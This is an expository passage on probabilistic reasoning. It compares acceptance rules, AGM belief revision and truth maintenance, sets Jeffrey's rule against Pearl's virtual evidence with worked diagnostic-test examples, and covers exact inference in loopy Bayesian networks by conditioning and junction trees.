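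This view also resolves a puzzle in Harman's *Change in View* (2008), a chapter from a book first published in 1986. Mary buys a ticket in a state lottery. If she is justified in believing that it will lose, it's hard to see why she is justified in buying it. Yet people readily say she knows things she has read in a newspaper, even though newspapers get important stories wrong and some of those stories are less likely to be true than her ticket is to lose. For Jeffrey, there is nothing more to settle once Mary has a probability for each claim. She can buy the ticket if the prize is big enough, and rely on the newspaper if a mistake would do her little harm.

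Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, disagreed that a reasoner could have probabilities without full beliefs. She can spread probability only over the possibilities she takes seriously, and her full beliefs determine which those are. In the lottery, she spreads it over 1,000 tickets because she fully believes that exactly one will win. Levi thought that full beliefs could change too, but that giving one up was a separate step that needed its own reason. The investigator who set suspect 1's probability to 1 would need such a step to lower it.

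Levi also held that probabilities alone can't determine what to accept, because acceptance also depends on what the inquirer wants to find out and how much risk of error she will take. In an early version of his theory, an inquirer with n equally informative possible answers rejects any answer with a probability below q/n, where q is between 0 and 1 and is higher for bolder inquirers. If q is 0.5 and she asks which of the 1,000 tickets wins, the limit is 0.0005. Each answer has a probability of 0.001, so she rejects none. If she asks only whether ticket 1 wins, the limit is 0.25. "Yes" has a probability of 0.001, so she rejects it and accepts that the ticket loses. The contradiction returns only if she asks this about every ticket and combines the answers. A drawback of the theory is that what she accepts depends on how she phrases the question.

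### Can a limited mind keep all the probabilities?

Jeffrey's position requires the reasoner to keep and update probabilities for everything that matters to her. Harman thought no human mind could do this. To be ready for whatever evidence might come, she would need probabilities for combinations of her beliefs. With 300 yes/no beliefs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are particles in the observable universe. Harman concluded that people must mostly believe things outright.

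Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replied that this is only the worst case, and that Bayesian networks avoid it by exploiting the fact that most beliefs affect each other only indirectly. His beliefs about the corner grocery matter to his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there, and the paper might be a forgery. Once he has settled that the paper is genuine, he can ignore the grocery. If none of the 300 beliefs has more than four parents, the tables need at most 4,800 numbers. Millgram conceded that Harman would be right about someone whose beliefs all directly affected one another.

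Pearl's reply is strongest for singly connected networks, where updating is fast. Real beliefs probably form many loops, which can make the computation exponential again. He thought people can't do the exact calculation in such cases, and guessed that they pass messages as if the loops weren't there.

Networks also don't help with evidence that nobody anticipated. If Mary reads that the lottery's drum was badly balanced, and her network has no variable for the drum, she can't conditionalize on the news until she adds the variable and its tables. So Harman is still right that a reasoner must prepare for evidence in advance, even if the preparation takes much less work than he thought.

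### How accepted beliefs get withdrawn

Anyone who does accept statements needs a way to take them back. The best-known logical account is the AGM theory of expansion, contraction and revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. To revise by p, a reasoner first contracts her beliefs just enough that "not p" no longer follows from them, and then expands them by p. There are usually several ways to contract, and in this theory she removes the least entrenched beliefs, those she would give up most readily.

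In an example from Dragoni (1997), in *Belief revision*, an observer notices a man eating an ice cream. He must have bought it at A or B, the only shops that sell it, so A or B is open. The lights are on in A, so the observer accepts that A is open, but then learns that it is closed. She contracts her beliefs by removing "A is open", but keeps the more entrenched "A or B is open". After adding "A is closed", she can deduce that B is open.

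A network reaches nearly the same conclusion using probabilities. Suppose that each shop is open with probability 0.5, that seeing a man with an ice cream is ten times as likely if at least one shop is open, and that lights in A are 20 times as likely if A is open. Given both observations, the probability that A is open is 0.97 and that B is open is 0.51. The ice cream is only weak evidence that B is open, because A probably explains it. When A turns out to be closed, the probability that B is open rises to 0.91. The remaining 0.09 is the probability that the man brought his ice cream from somewhere else, which the AGM reasoner has ruled out.

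AGM's requirement to remove as little as possible can also bring back beliefs that nobody has any reason to hold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader believes from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. In the AGM theory, she must now believe again in both the son and the daughter, because her contraction left in place the statement "if Cleopatra had a child, Cleopatra had a son and a daughter". In a network, discrediting the book removes its effect on both variables. If a son and a daughter then each have an independent probability of 0.5, learning that there was a child raises each to 0.67 and the probability of both to only 0.33.

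Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle developed for artificial intelligence programs in 1979, handle such cases better because they record why the program holds each belief. When a belief is dropped, the program uses these records to find the beliefs it supported and deletes those too, unless they have other support. For example, John finds the cereal cupboard empty and concludes that he needs to go shopping and that Mary finished the cereal. From the belief that Mary finished the cereal, he concludes that she has had breakfast and that she owes him a new box. If he then learns that Mary had toast, a truth maintenance system in his place would delete "Mary finished the cereal" and then "Mary owes me a box". It would keep "Mary has had breakfast", which the toast now supports, and the need to go shopping, which the empty cupboard still supports.

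Like pi and lambda, these pointers record where each piece of support comes from, but they don't record how strong it is. If two laboratories independently link a print to a suspect and one withdraws its report, the program's belief doesn't change because the other report still supports it, while a network lowers the probability. When several assumptions together lead to a contradiction, the program needs a policy for choosing which to drop. Pearl pointed out that dropping as few as possible is a form of choosing the most probable explanation, with all the assumptions treated as equally probable. In the circuit, that policy would attribute the fault to either X1 or X3 alone, without preferring X1.

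Harman objected that people don't store their reasons and would clutter their minds if they did. He preferred a theory in which people keep a belief unless they have a special reason to doubt it, and change their beliefs when doing so makes those beliefs more coherent. Millgram answered that computers can easily store reasons, and that Harman's alternative may be much harder, since it seems to require adding up the support that beliefs give each other along every possible path. Harman's view still has some merit as a description of people. Pearl agreed that people often forget the evidence and keep the conclusion, which would explain why they hold on to a belief after someone discredits the evidence for it.

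### Acceptance rules that follow the probabilities

A reasoner might want to use both methods, accepting statements for everyday purposes while still keeping track of her probabilities. She should then reach the same beliefs whether she accepts some statements and revises them after learning E, or conditionalizes on E first and then applies her acceptance rule.

The Lockean rule handles new evidence badly, even where it avoids the lottery paradox. Lin and Kelly take three tickets with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning and a threshold of 3/4. Tickets 2 and 3 each lose with probability 3/4, so the reasoner accepts both statements and concludes that ticket 1 wins. The organisers then withdraw ticket 3. Ticket 1's probability of winning rises to 2/3, but ticket 2's probability of losing falls to 2/3, below the threshold. The reasoner therefore stops believing that ticket 1 wins, even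 though it has become more likely to win.

Lin and Kelly recommend rejecting any answer that is less than, say, a third as probable as the most probable one, and accepting that the truth is among the rest. Conditionalization preserves the ratios between the surviving answers, so learning that ticket 3 lost can't change how tickets 1 and 2 compare. Hannes Leitgeb's rule instead requires that a reasoner's accepted beliefs, taken together, stay more probable than not whatever she learns that is compatible with them. This amounts to requiring that every possibility she leaves open be more probable than all those she rules out combined.

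| Rule | Accepted at first (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | Accepted after ticket 3 is out (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean, threshold 3/4 | ticket 1 wins | 1 or 2 wins |
| Odds of more than 3 | nothing | 1 or 2 wins |
| Leitgeb | nothing | ticket 1 wins |

In Kyburg's fair lottery, both newer rules accept only that some ticket wins, so neither leads to a contradiction. But under Leitgeb's rule, in the three-ticket case, a reasoner who learns that ticket 3 is out will accept that ticket 1 wins and so that ticket 2 loses. If she learns instead that ticket 3 has won, she will also accept that ticket 2 loses. She knows she will accept this either way, but she doesn't accept it now. Lin and Kelly regard this as a defect because it prevents reasoning by cases.

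Their own rule has a worse problem in large lotteries. If one person has four tickets and 999 others have one each, she is four times as likely to win as anyone else. The rule therefore rejects all the others and accepts that she wins, although the probability is 0.004. With a higher odds threshold, the same problem arises if she has more tickets and the lottery has more players. Leitgeb's rule accepts nothing here, because it never accepts anything less probable than one half. That seems the more important virtue in practice.

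Neither rule fits the AGM theory. Lin and Kelly proved that when a question has at least three possible answers, no acceptance rule that meets a few mild conditions can both agree with conditionalization and obey AGM. The conditions include never accepting a contradiction and sometimes accepting a definite answer. In their example, at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. The probability is 0.60 that Nogot owns one, 0.24 that Havit does and 0.16 that neither does. Under the odds rule with a threshold of three, the reasoner accepts only that one of the two owns a Ford. She then learns that Nogot doesn't. This doesn't contradict her belief, so AGM requires her to keep it and conclude that Havit owns one. Conditionalization gives Havit 0.6 and neither 0.4, and those odds are below the threshold. She had believed that one of them owned a Ford mostly because of Nogot. The man's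 ice cream, by contrast, was evidence that a shop was open whether or not that shop was A.

Philosophers are still working on such rules. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) examines the logic of belief change under Leitgeb's rule. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) proposes another account, whose principles are much weaker than AGM's but stronger than the Lockean rule's.

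### What a Bayesian network takes for granted

Someone using the network for Kyburg's lottery never has to accept that a ticket loses before the organisers announce it. But the network gives a probability of 1 to the statement that exactly one of the 1,000 tickets wins, because its variable has no value for a cancelled draw or two winning tickets. Every network in this account likewise depends on its builder's choice of variables, their possible values, the arrows between them and the numbers in the tables. Propagation changes the degrees of belief but none of these choices. The user therefore treats the statements built into the network as true in further reasoning, and in that sense has accepted them, much as Levi said she must.

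Such assumptions can cause serious errors. Suppose that the organiser's brother holds ticket 1 every week and wins three weeks running. In a network where every draw is fair and independent of the others, three such wins have a probability of one in a billion, but ticket 1's probability of winning the fourth draw is still 0.001. The network could instead include a variable for whether the lottery is rigged in the brother's favour, with a prior of 0.0001. If a rigged draw always picks his ticket, each win multiplies the odds of rigging by 1,000. The probability of rigging rises to 0.09 after the first win and 0.99 after the second.

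A follower of Jeffrey can reply that this only shows that the builder should have given rigging a probability from the start. That is a good reply for any particular assumption. A builder who is unsure about the arrows can also assign probabilities to several graphs and average the probabilities they produce. But her list of graphs is then fixed and has to leave something out. Improbable evidence isn't a reliable sign of an omission, since every possible result of a fair lottery has a probability of only 0.001.

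A builder makes these assumptions before the evidence comes in, whereas "ticket 1 loses" is accepted when its probability passes some threshold. Valid tables on a graph without cycles also can't contradict each other. The lottery paradox therefore can't arise inside the network. But AGM and truth maintenance both include a procedure for withdrawing an accepted statement, and belief propagation has none for withdrawing an arrow or adding a value. Somebody has to notice that the network is wrong, change it and re-enter the old evidence, which is possible only if they have kept it.

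## The test result read in poor light: what to do when the evidence itself is uncertain

The builder of a network accepts its structure, and anyone who conditionalizes also accepts the evidence, because conditionalization fixes the probability of that evidence at 1 (Yablo 2026, *Fine-Grained Evidence*). When Joe's drug test came back positive, the reasoner permanently set the probability of a negative result to zero. She did not accept that Joe uses heroin, but she accepted the test result as firmly as the investigator accepted that suspect 1 was the killer.

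Richard Jeffrey, who wanted to do without acceptance altogether, thought people can learn from experience without becoming certain of any statement. His example, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The observer thinks it is probably green, perhaps blue and just possibly violet, so she has learned something about its colour without being sure what colour it is. She may have no words for exactly how it looked, and a safer but vaguer statement, such as "it looked greenish to me", would lose part of what she saw. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey denied that the senses work like telegraph lines that send us sentences to conditionalize on.

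Jeffrey answered with a more general rule for changing degrees of belief. Pearl kept conditionalization and applied it to the report of the evidence, using the virtual evidence he had introduced for the fingerprint laboratory. He discussed Jeffrey's proposal directly in a 1990 essay, *Jeffrey's Rule, Passage of Experience, and Neo-Bayesianism*.

### One test, two answers

Bart Jacobs, a computer scientist at Radboud University, has written several papers comparing the two methods. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) uses the example of a disease that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, so 5.85% of all tests are positive. The probability of disease is 15.4% after a clear positive and 0.1% after a clear negative. Now someone reads the test in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive.

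Jeffrey's rule sets the new probabilities of the test result directly, then averages the conditional beliefs with them as weights:

P_new(disease) = 0.8 × P(disease given positive) + 0.2 × P(disease given negative) = 0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.123.

By the law of total probability, any reasoner's belief in the disease is an average of this form, using her new conditional beliefs. Apart from the weights, Jeffrey's rule assumes only that these conditional beliefs haven't changed. The bad light affects how sure the reader is of the result, but not what a positive or negative result would mean.

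Pearl's method enters the reading as virtual evidence, with a likelihood of 0.8 if the test is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. The test node turns this list into a lambda message to the disease node:

- disease: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- no disease: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23

The reading is therefore 3.2 times as likely with the disease as without it, which raises the probability of disease from 0.01 to 0.031.

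The answers, 12% and 3%, differ because the two methods give the reasoner different beliefs about the test result. Jeffrey's method sets her new probability that the test is positive to 80%. Pearl's method treats the 80% as a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and multiplies her prior odds by it. Since only 5.85% of tests are positive, those odds were 0.062, and multiplying by 4 raises her probability that the test is positive to only 19.9%. Using 0.199 and 0.801 as the weights in Jeffrey's formula gives Pearl's answer of 3.1%.

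The table gives the results for other levels of confidence.

| Reader's confidence that the test is positive | Disease, by Jeffrey's rule | Test is positive, by Pearl's method | Disease, by Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5.85% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 54.1% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 15.2% | 86.0% | 13.2% |
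| 100% | 15.4% | 100% | 15.4% |

The two methods give the same answer when the reader is certain of the result, as *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves in a much more general setting. They differ in which reading leaves her beliefs unchanged. With Pearl's method it is 50%, because the evidence then favours neither result. With Jeffrey's rule it is 5.85%, the probability she already gave to a positive result. Under Jeffrey's rule, a reading of 50% raises her belief in the disease to 7.7%, because it makes a positive result far more probable than she had thought.

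Pearl's method can also give a higher probability than Jeffrey's rule. In *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) use an illness that a third of people have, a test that is positive for 75% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, and a result that is positive with 75% confidence. Pearl's method gives a probability of illness of 5/13, or 38.5%, and Jeffrey's rule gives 13/35, or 37.1%. A positive result had a probability of 58% to begin with. Pearl's method treats the 75% confidence as 3 to 1 evidence, which raises that probability to 81%, while Jeffrey's rule sets it to 75%. Di Lavore and colleagues trace the difference to when each method scales the numbers to add up to 1. Pearl's method scales once, at the end, while Jeffrey's rule scales the positive and negative cases separately and then mixes them.

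### Turning one rule into the other

*On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyses the two methods together and includes a way to translate between them. To get Jeffrey's answer from Pearl's method, the reasoner enters the likelihood ratio that would take her from her old belief about the test to her new one. This ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds, 4 / 0.0621, or about 64. With virtual evidence of 64 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the test node sends the disease node the message (58.0, 4.2), and the probability of disease is 12.3%.

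For a variable with more than two values, each entry in the list is the new belief in that value divided by the old one. For the test this is (0.8 / 0.0585, 0.2 / 0.9415), or (13.7, 0.21), which has the same ratio. To translate in the other direction, the reasoner runs belief propagation with the virtual evidence, reads off BEL for the test, and uses it as the weights in Jeffrey's rule.

*Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) gives the practical reason for translating Jeffrey's kind of evidence into virtual evidence. Jeffrey's rule rescales the entries of the joint distribution, which a Bayesian network never writes out in full. A program that already accepts virtual evidence can instead compute BEL for the variable, divide the new probabilities by it, and enter the resulting list as virtual evidence. This needs no new message rules, but the program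 must repeat the division whenever the old belief has changed.

*Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) examines a type of neural network whose units pass each other summaries of probability distributions. It shows that a formula that had been presented as an approximation of one of the two rules, Jeffrey's or Pearl's, is exactly the other. Which rule a message follows depends on whether the formula divides it by the distribution the receiving unit already expected, a step that is easy to leave out.

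### What "80% sure" can mean

Since each method can reproduce the other, the choice between them depends on what the person reading the test means by "80% sure". Goldszmidt and Pearl named two possibilities in 1996. If she means "all things considered", the 80% is her final belief, which already includes how rare positive tests are. If she means "nothing else considered", it describes only how strongly the test's appearance favours one result over the other. Chan and Darwiche draw the same distinction, noting that Jeffrey's input depends on earlier beliefs as well as the strength of the evidence, while Pearl's depends only on the strength.

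Suppose a nurse reads the tests of 10,000 patients and misreads one in five, whether the test is positive or negative. Of these tests, 585 are positive and 9,415 are negative. She reads 468 of the positives and 1,883 of the negatives as positive, 2,351 in all. Only 74 of those 2,351 patients have the disease, which matches the 3.1% from Pearl's method. A doctor who used Jeffrey's rule on her readings would overestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

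Suppose instead that the nurse knows that about 6% of tests are positive, has taken that into account, and is still 80% sure this one is positive. She must then have seen something about 64 times as likely on a positive test as on a negative one, and the probability of disease is 12.3%. A doctor who treated her 80% as a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 would count the rarity of positive tests twice.

So the doctor should ask the nurse which she means, or find out how often she is right. If she doesn't know how common positive tests are, she can only be giving the second kind of report. Some writers are less sure that there is an answer. In a 2025 talk, *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning*, Jacobs used the same test with a prior of 10%, where Jeffrey's rule gives 54% and Pearl's method gives 26%. Jacobs asked which a doctor should use and called the general question unclear.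 *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports that most earlier writers comparing the methods were reluctant to say when each is appropriate. Part of the difficulty is that written problems often give a percentage without the information needed to interpret it.

In his machine learning textbook, David Barber asks for the probability of a burglary if we are 70% sure that we heard the alarm. With his tables, in which a burglary has a prior of 0.01 and the alarm is very reliable, Jeffrey's rule gives 69% and Pearl's method gives 2%. Barber's answer is 69%, which is right if we are 70% sure, all things considered, that the alarm rang. But the alarm has a prior probability of 1%, so reaching 70% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 231 to 1. A faint, distant noise is unlikely to be that strong.

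The same ambiguity arises when a program reads the evidence. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses virtual evidence to combine a neural network's reading of medical notes with a Bayesian network. If the neural network gives a yes/no variable a probability of 0.8, the method enters 0.8 in the table of an added child node. This leaves the Bayesian network's priors unchanged and allows several readings of the same variable. But a classifier's 0.8 usually reflects how common positive cases were in its training data. If half the training cases were positive, 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If only 5.85% were, it corresponds to 64 to 1, and entering it as 4 to 1 discards most of the evidence.

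### Two tests in either order

Suppose the patient takes the test twice, the two tests err independently, and the light is poor both times. The reader is 80% sure that one test is positive and 40% sure that the other is.

Treated as virtual evidence, the two readings multiply the odds of disease by 3.22 and 0.71. The probability of disease ends at 2.3% whichever reading comes first. The second reading counts slightly against the disease because, at 40%, the reader thinks what she sees fits a negative test better.

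Jeffrey's rule gives different answers in the two orders:

| | 80% test first | 40% test first |
|---|---|---|
| Disease before any test | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Disease after the first reading | 12.3% | 6.2% |
| Disease after the second reading | 29.5% | 43.7% |

The 40% reading raises the probability of disease in both columns because the reasoner expected a much lower figure. In the first column, she gave the second test only a 15% chance of being positive, so moving to 40% amounts to a likelihood ratio of 3.6. In the second column, she started from 5.85%, so the same move amounts to a ratio of 10.7. The 80% reading amounts to a ratio of 64 when it comes first and 35 when it comes second.

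Many writers have seen this as a defect in Jeffrey's rule, since the order in which people receive evidence should not affect what they conclude. Wagner, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, disagrees. The two columns describe different evidence, even though the percentages are the same. Two people learn the same thing if their experiences multiply their odds by the same factor, not if they end up with the same belief. If we apply the factors from the first column, 64 and 3.6, in reverse order, the probability of disease is 29.5% again. This is a good defence of the rule, but it measures evidence as Pearl does, by how much it multiplies the odds.

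The second update also disturbs the first. In the left column, the reasoner first sets the probability that the first test was positive at 80%. The second reading makes the disease more probable, which raises that figure to 84%. If the figures set for both tests are supposed to be final beliefs, the first is now wrong. Peng and colleagues deal with this by repeating the two updates in turn until both tests have the probabilities set for them. For these two tests, the procedure gives a 28.9% probability of disease whichever test comes first.

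### Correction and improvement

Jacobs's 2018 paper describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's method as improvement. With Jeffrey's rule, the reasoner adjusts to a state of affairs that differs from what she predicted, while with Pearl's method she combines a piece of evidence with what she already believes. Jacobs admits this is only a rough guide to choosing between them.

The paper illustrates the distinction with an example from the economists and philosophers Franz Dietrich, Christian List and Richard Bradley. Ann is thinking of hiring Bob. She gives him a 50% chance of being competent, which would rise to 80% if she learned that he has relevant experience. She opens a letter from him to find out, but first notices that his English is poor, which lowers her belief in his competence to 12.5%. She then reads that he is experienced and raises it to 36%. Jacobs treats the bad English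 as a surprise that calls for correction, and the experience as ordinary evidence.

Ann's example shows how useful Jeffrey's rule can be when evidence arrives that her network has no variable for. She has no table for how competent applicants write, but she can still state her new belief. Virtual evidence would give the same 12.5% and 36% if she judged such English seven times as probable from an incompetent applicant as from a competent one. Either rule can therefore handle the unexpected evidence, though she may find it easier to state her new belief than a ratio.

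"Correction" and "improvement" also have exact mathematical meanings. Pearl's update makes the evidence more probable on average. In the original example, the probability that a further test on the patient would produce such a reading rises from 0.235 to 0.246. After Jeffrey's update, the reasoner's prediction is at least as close to the distribution she observed as it was before. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) gives a simple proof of this, with distance measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another.

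That proof is about a different task, estimating an unknown distribution from many observations. Suppose 80% of the tests in a town are clearly positive, and a health officer wants to know what share of the town is ill. If she starts from 1% and applies Jeffrey's rule repeatedly, her estimate rises to 12%, then 58%, 79% and 85%, approaching 88%. At 88%, she would expect 80% of tests to be positive, so the rule no longer changes her estimate. A doctor with one doubtful test must not repeat the update, because she would be counting the same reading more than once, as the murder investigators did when they kept passing the laboratory's report back and forth.

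### Three clear tests and seventeen answers

The methods can also differ when every result is clear, if there are several results. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) describes sending a short problem to about a hundred academic colleagues in AI and medical statistics, 17 of whom replied. In the problem, 5% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 40% of the healthy. Three tests give two positives and one negative. Jacobs asked how likely this outcome was, how likely disease is now, and how likely three more tests would be to give the same outcome.

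When there are several test results, Jeffrey's rule averages the updates, while Pearl's method multiplies the likelihoods. Suppose the probability of disease starts at 5%, and would be 10.6% after one positive test or 0.9% after one negative test. For two positive results and one negative, Jeffrey's rule takes two thirds of the first figure plus one third of the second, which gives 7.3%. Pearl's method gives 4.3%, so it lowers the probability of disease where Jeffrey's rule raises it.

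Jacobs finds the higher figure more natural because the reasoner expected 42.5% of tests to be positive and 67% were. But that argument fails for a single patient. Each positive result is only 2.25 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, so the two together multiply the odds of disease by about 5. The negative result is six times as probable in a healthy person, so it divides the odds by 6. A patient with two positive results and one negative is therefore slightly less likely to be ill than someone who hasn't been tested, provided that the tests err independently.

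The 7.3% is the right answer if the three tests come from three different people and the question is what share of them is probably ill. Jacobs draws a similar distinction, calling Jeffrey's approach epidemiological and Pearl's clinical. The problem was deliberately unclear about whether one person took all the tests, and respondents were asked to state how they had interpreted it.

Most of the AI researchers treated the tests as coming from one person and gave Pearl's answers throughout. Most of the medical statisticians answered the first question as if each test were on a new person. None of the 17 used Jeffrey's update for the second question, and three of the statisticians combined Jeffrey's likelihood with Pearl's update. Jacobs chose the numbers so that such a mixture would give a strange result:

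| How one computes the probability of two positives and one negative | Before updating | After Jeffrey's update | After Pearl's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey: each test on a new person | 0.3116 | 0.3223 | 0.3081 |
| Pearl: all tests on one person | 0.2858 | 0.2847 | 0.2861 |

Learning from an outcome should not make someone think that outcome less likely, but it does in both mixed cases. The differences are small, and Jacobs says that 17 replies are too few for general conclusions. Some of the disagreement comes from the wording, which respondents interpreted differently. The three who changed their interpretation between questions did make a mistake, though it didn't seem to trouble them.

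With other numbers, the gap is larger and points the other way. In the 2025 talk, where the prior is 10% and only 5% of healthy people test positive, two positives and one negative give 79% with Pearl's method and 45% with Jeffrey's rule. (Jacobs's slides print 49% for the second, but the averaging formula gives 45%.)

### What the reasoner is still certain of

Pearl's method still requires some certainty. The reasoner gives probability 1 to having received the report, so Jeffrey could ask how she knows that. But she is much less exposed to this objection than before, because the test result itself stays uncertain, and repeating the test in daylight can still raise or lower its probability. If she thinks she may have misheard the nurse, she can use a weaker likelihood ratio or add a node for what the nurse actually said.

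An online discussion, *Virtual evidence requires probability functions to take arguments*, raises a subtler objection, that these arguments lie outside the model. Before the nurse spoke, the network had no variable for her report, so strictly speaking there was nothing to conditionalize on, and the likelihoods came from outside. This is true but not a serious problem, because any list of likelihoods can serve as the table of an added node. Since only the ratios matter, the reasoner doesn't have to say how probable the report was beforehand.

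Jeffrey's rule has the same gap, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the input problem. The formula follows from the probability calculus, so nobody can use it to learn from experience without first deciding which probabilities the experience should change, and to what. For the test, the nurse has to judge this, and virtual evidence needs a judgment too. But the ratio of 4 to 1 in Pearl's version is easier to check, by giving the nurse a hundred tests with known results and counting her errors. Her final belief is harder to check because it would change with every new group of patients.

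Both methods also assume that the look of the test affects the probability of disease only through whether the result is positive or negative. Suppose that a test can also turn positive because its chemicals have expired, and that expired tests usually show a brownish line. A reader who sees a brownish line may become more confident that the test is positive but less confident that a positive result means disease. Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's added node would both leave the 15.4% probability of disease given a positive test unchanged. Yablo's active conditioning generalizes Jeffrey's rule to cases like this, in which learning that something is true also changes our view of what made it true. In a Bayesian network, we can add a variable for expired chemicals, with arrows to the result and to the colour of the line, so that the colour affects the probability of disease through both the result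 and the possibility of expiry.

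## Medical diagnosis: exact answers when the network has loops

Adding a node for expired chemicals to the network for the doubtful test creates a loop. Expiry affects the colour of the line directly and also by changing the result. Two paths now connect expiry and colour, but the message rules allow only one path between any two nodes.

Medical networks have many loops because diseases share symptoms. Flu and pneumonia both cause fever and coughing, so a path runs from flu to fever, pneumonia, cough and back to flu. If a patient has both symptoms, the fever node's message to flu depends on how probable pneumonia is, since pneumonia could explain the fever away. That probability depends on the cough node's message to pneumonia, which depends in turn on how probable flu is. The probability of flu already reflects the fever, so the flu node counts the evidence from the fever again. Pearl warned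 in 1986 that messages may circulate like this indefinitely without settling on the correct beliefs. A loop can also form when no two diseases share more than one symptom. In the four-disease example, D1, D2 and D3 form one because each pair shares a symptom.

### An error before any evidence arrives

Pearl's standard six-variable graph has two loops, one through x1, x2, x5 and x3 and a smaller one through x1, x2 and x4. In a medical example with illustrative numbers, x1 is a disease that 20% of a clinic's patients have. It causes each of two complications, x2 and x3, with probability 0.8, and patients without the disease get each one with probability 0.1. A patient with at least one complication is drowsy (x5) with probability 0.8, and a patient with neither is drowsy with probability 0.05. A relative reports drowsiness (x6) with probability 0.8 if the patient is drowsy and 0.2 if not. A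 blood test, x4, depends on x1 and x2, but nobody has done it, so it doesn't affect the other beliefs.

Before the relative says anything, each complication has a probability of 0.24. The message rules multiply the two pi messages at x5, so they put the probability that the patient has both complications at 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058. The correct probability is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.136, because the disease tends to produce both. The rules therefore give drowsiness a probability of 0.367 instead of the correct 0.308.

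### Conditioning: fixing a variable

One exact repair, called conditioning, pretends to know x1. A known common cause blocks the path between its effects, so fixing x1 breaks both loops and the message rules work again. The program runs them once with x1 set to "yes" and once with x1 set to "no". Here are the two runs after the relative has reported drowsiness:

| | Disease fixed at "yes" | Disease fixed at "no" |
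|---|---|---|
| Message from x5 to x2 (yes, no) | (0.68, 0.59) | (0.68, 0.275) |
| Multiplied by x2's probabilities | (0.544, 0.118) | (0.068, 0.2475) |
| Sum, the probability of the report | 0.662 | 0.3155 |
| BEL(x2 = yes) | 0.822 | 0.216 |
| Prior of the disease value × sum | 0.1324 | 0.2524 |
| New probability of the disease value | 0.344 | 0.656 |

The program then averages the two beliefs about x2, weighted by the new probabilities of x1: 0.344 × 0.822 + 0.656 × 0.216 = 0.424. Using the prior probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, would give 0.337, which is too low because the relative's report has also made the disease more probable.

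Conditioning treats a statement as true during one run, but it isn't acceptance, because the program also runs with the opposite assumption and keeps a weight for each. Pearl thought people do much the same when they find a probability hard to estimate. They assume something that makes the question easier, then assume the opposite and see how much the answer changes.

Fixing x2 would also break both loops, but fixing x3 would leave the smaller one. Fixing x5 would not break the larger loop, because two arrows meet head-to-head there and knowing x5 makes its causes dependent. Fixing c yes/no variables takes 2^c runs. Suermondt and Cooper proved in *Probabilistic inference in multiply connected belief networks using loop cutsets* (1990) that finding the best set of variables to fix is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds. They also gave a quick method that finds a small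 set, though not necessarily the smallest.

### Clustering: merging variables

The other repair groups variables into clusters that overlap and form a tree. Pearl gives this chain for the six-variable graph, with the shared variables written on each link:

{x1, x2, x4} — x1, x2 — {x1, x2, x3} — x2, x3 — {x2, x3, x5} — x5 — {x5, x6}

Each cluster has a table with an entry for every combination of its variables' values, and neighbouring clusters send each other messages about the variables they share. The relative's report enters at {x5, x6}, which sends (0.8, 0.2) to {x2, x3, x5}. That cluster sums over x5 and sends {x1, x2, x3} one number for each combination of the two complications: 0.68 if the patient has at least one and 0.23 if the patient has neither. The message rules failed because they sent separate beliefs about x2 and x3 instead of one message about the pair. Multiplying this message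 by the joint probabilities of x1, x2 and x3, summing over x1 and scaling gives 0.240 for both complications, 0.184 for each one alone and 0.392 for neither. The probability of x2 is therefore 0.240 + 0.184 = 0.424, the same as with conditioning.

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, turned clustering into a general procedure, now usually called the junction tree method. It has four steps:

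1. Link any two parents of the same child and drop the arrowheads.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Make a cluster of each largest group in which every variable has a link to every other.
4. Join the clusters into a tree and pass messages along it.

In the six-variable graph, step 1 links x2 and x3 because both are parents of x5. That link is also the shortcut required in the larger loop, so step 3 produces Pearl's four clusters.

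The tree must satisfy one condition: if two clusters contain the same variable, every cluster on the path between them must contain it too (Shenoy, 1997, *Binary Join Trees for Computing Marginals in the Shenoy-Shafer Architecture*). Otherwise two parts of the tree could have different beliefs about that variable, with no message to reconcile them.

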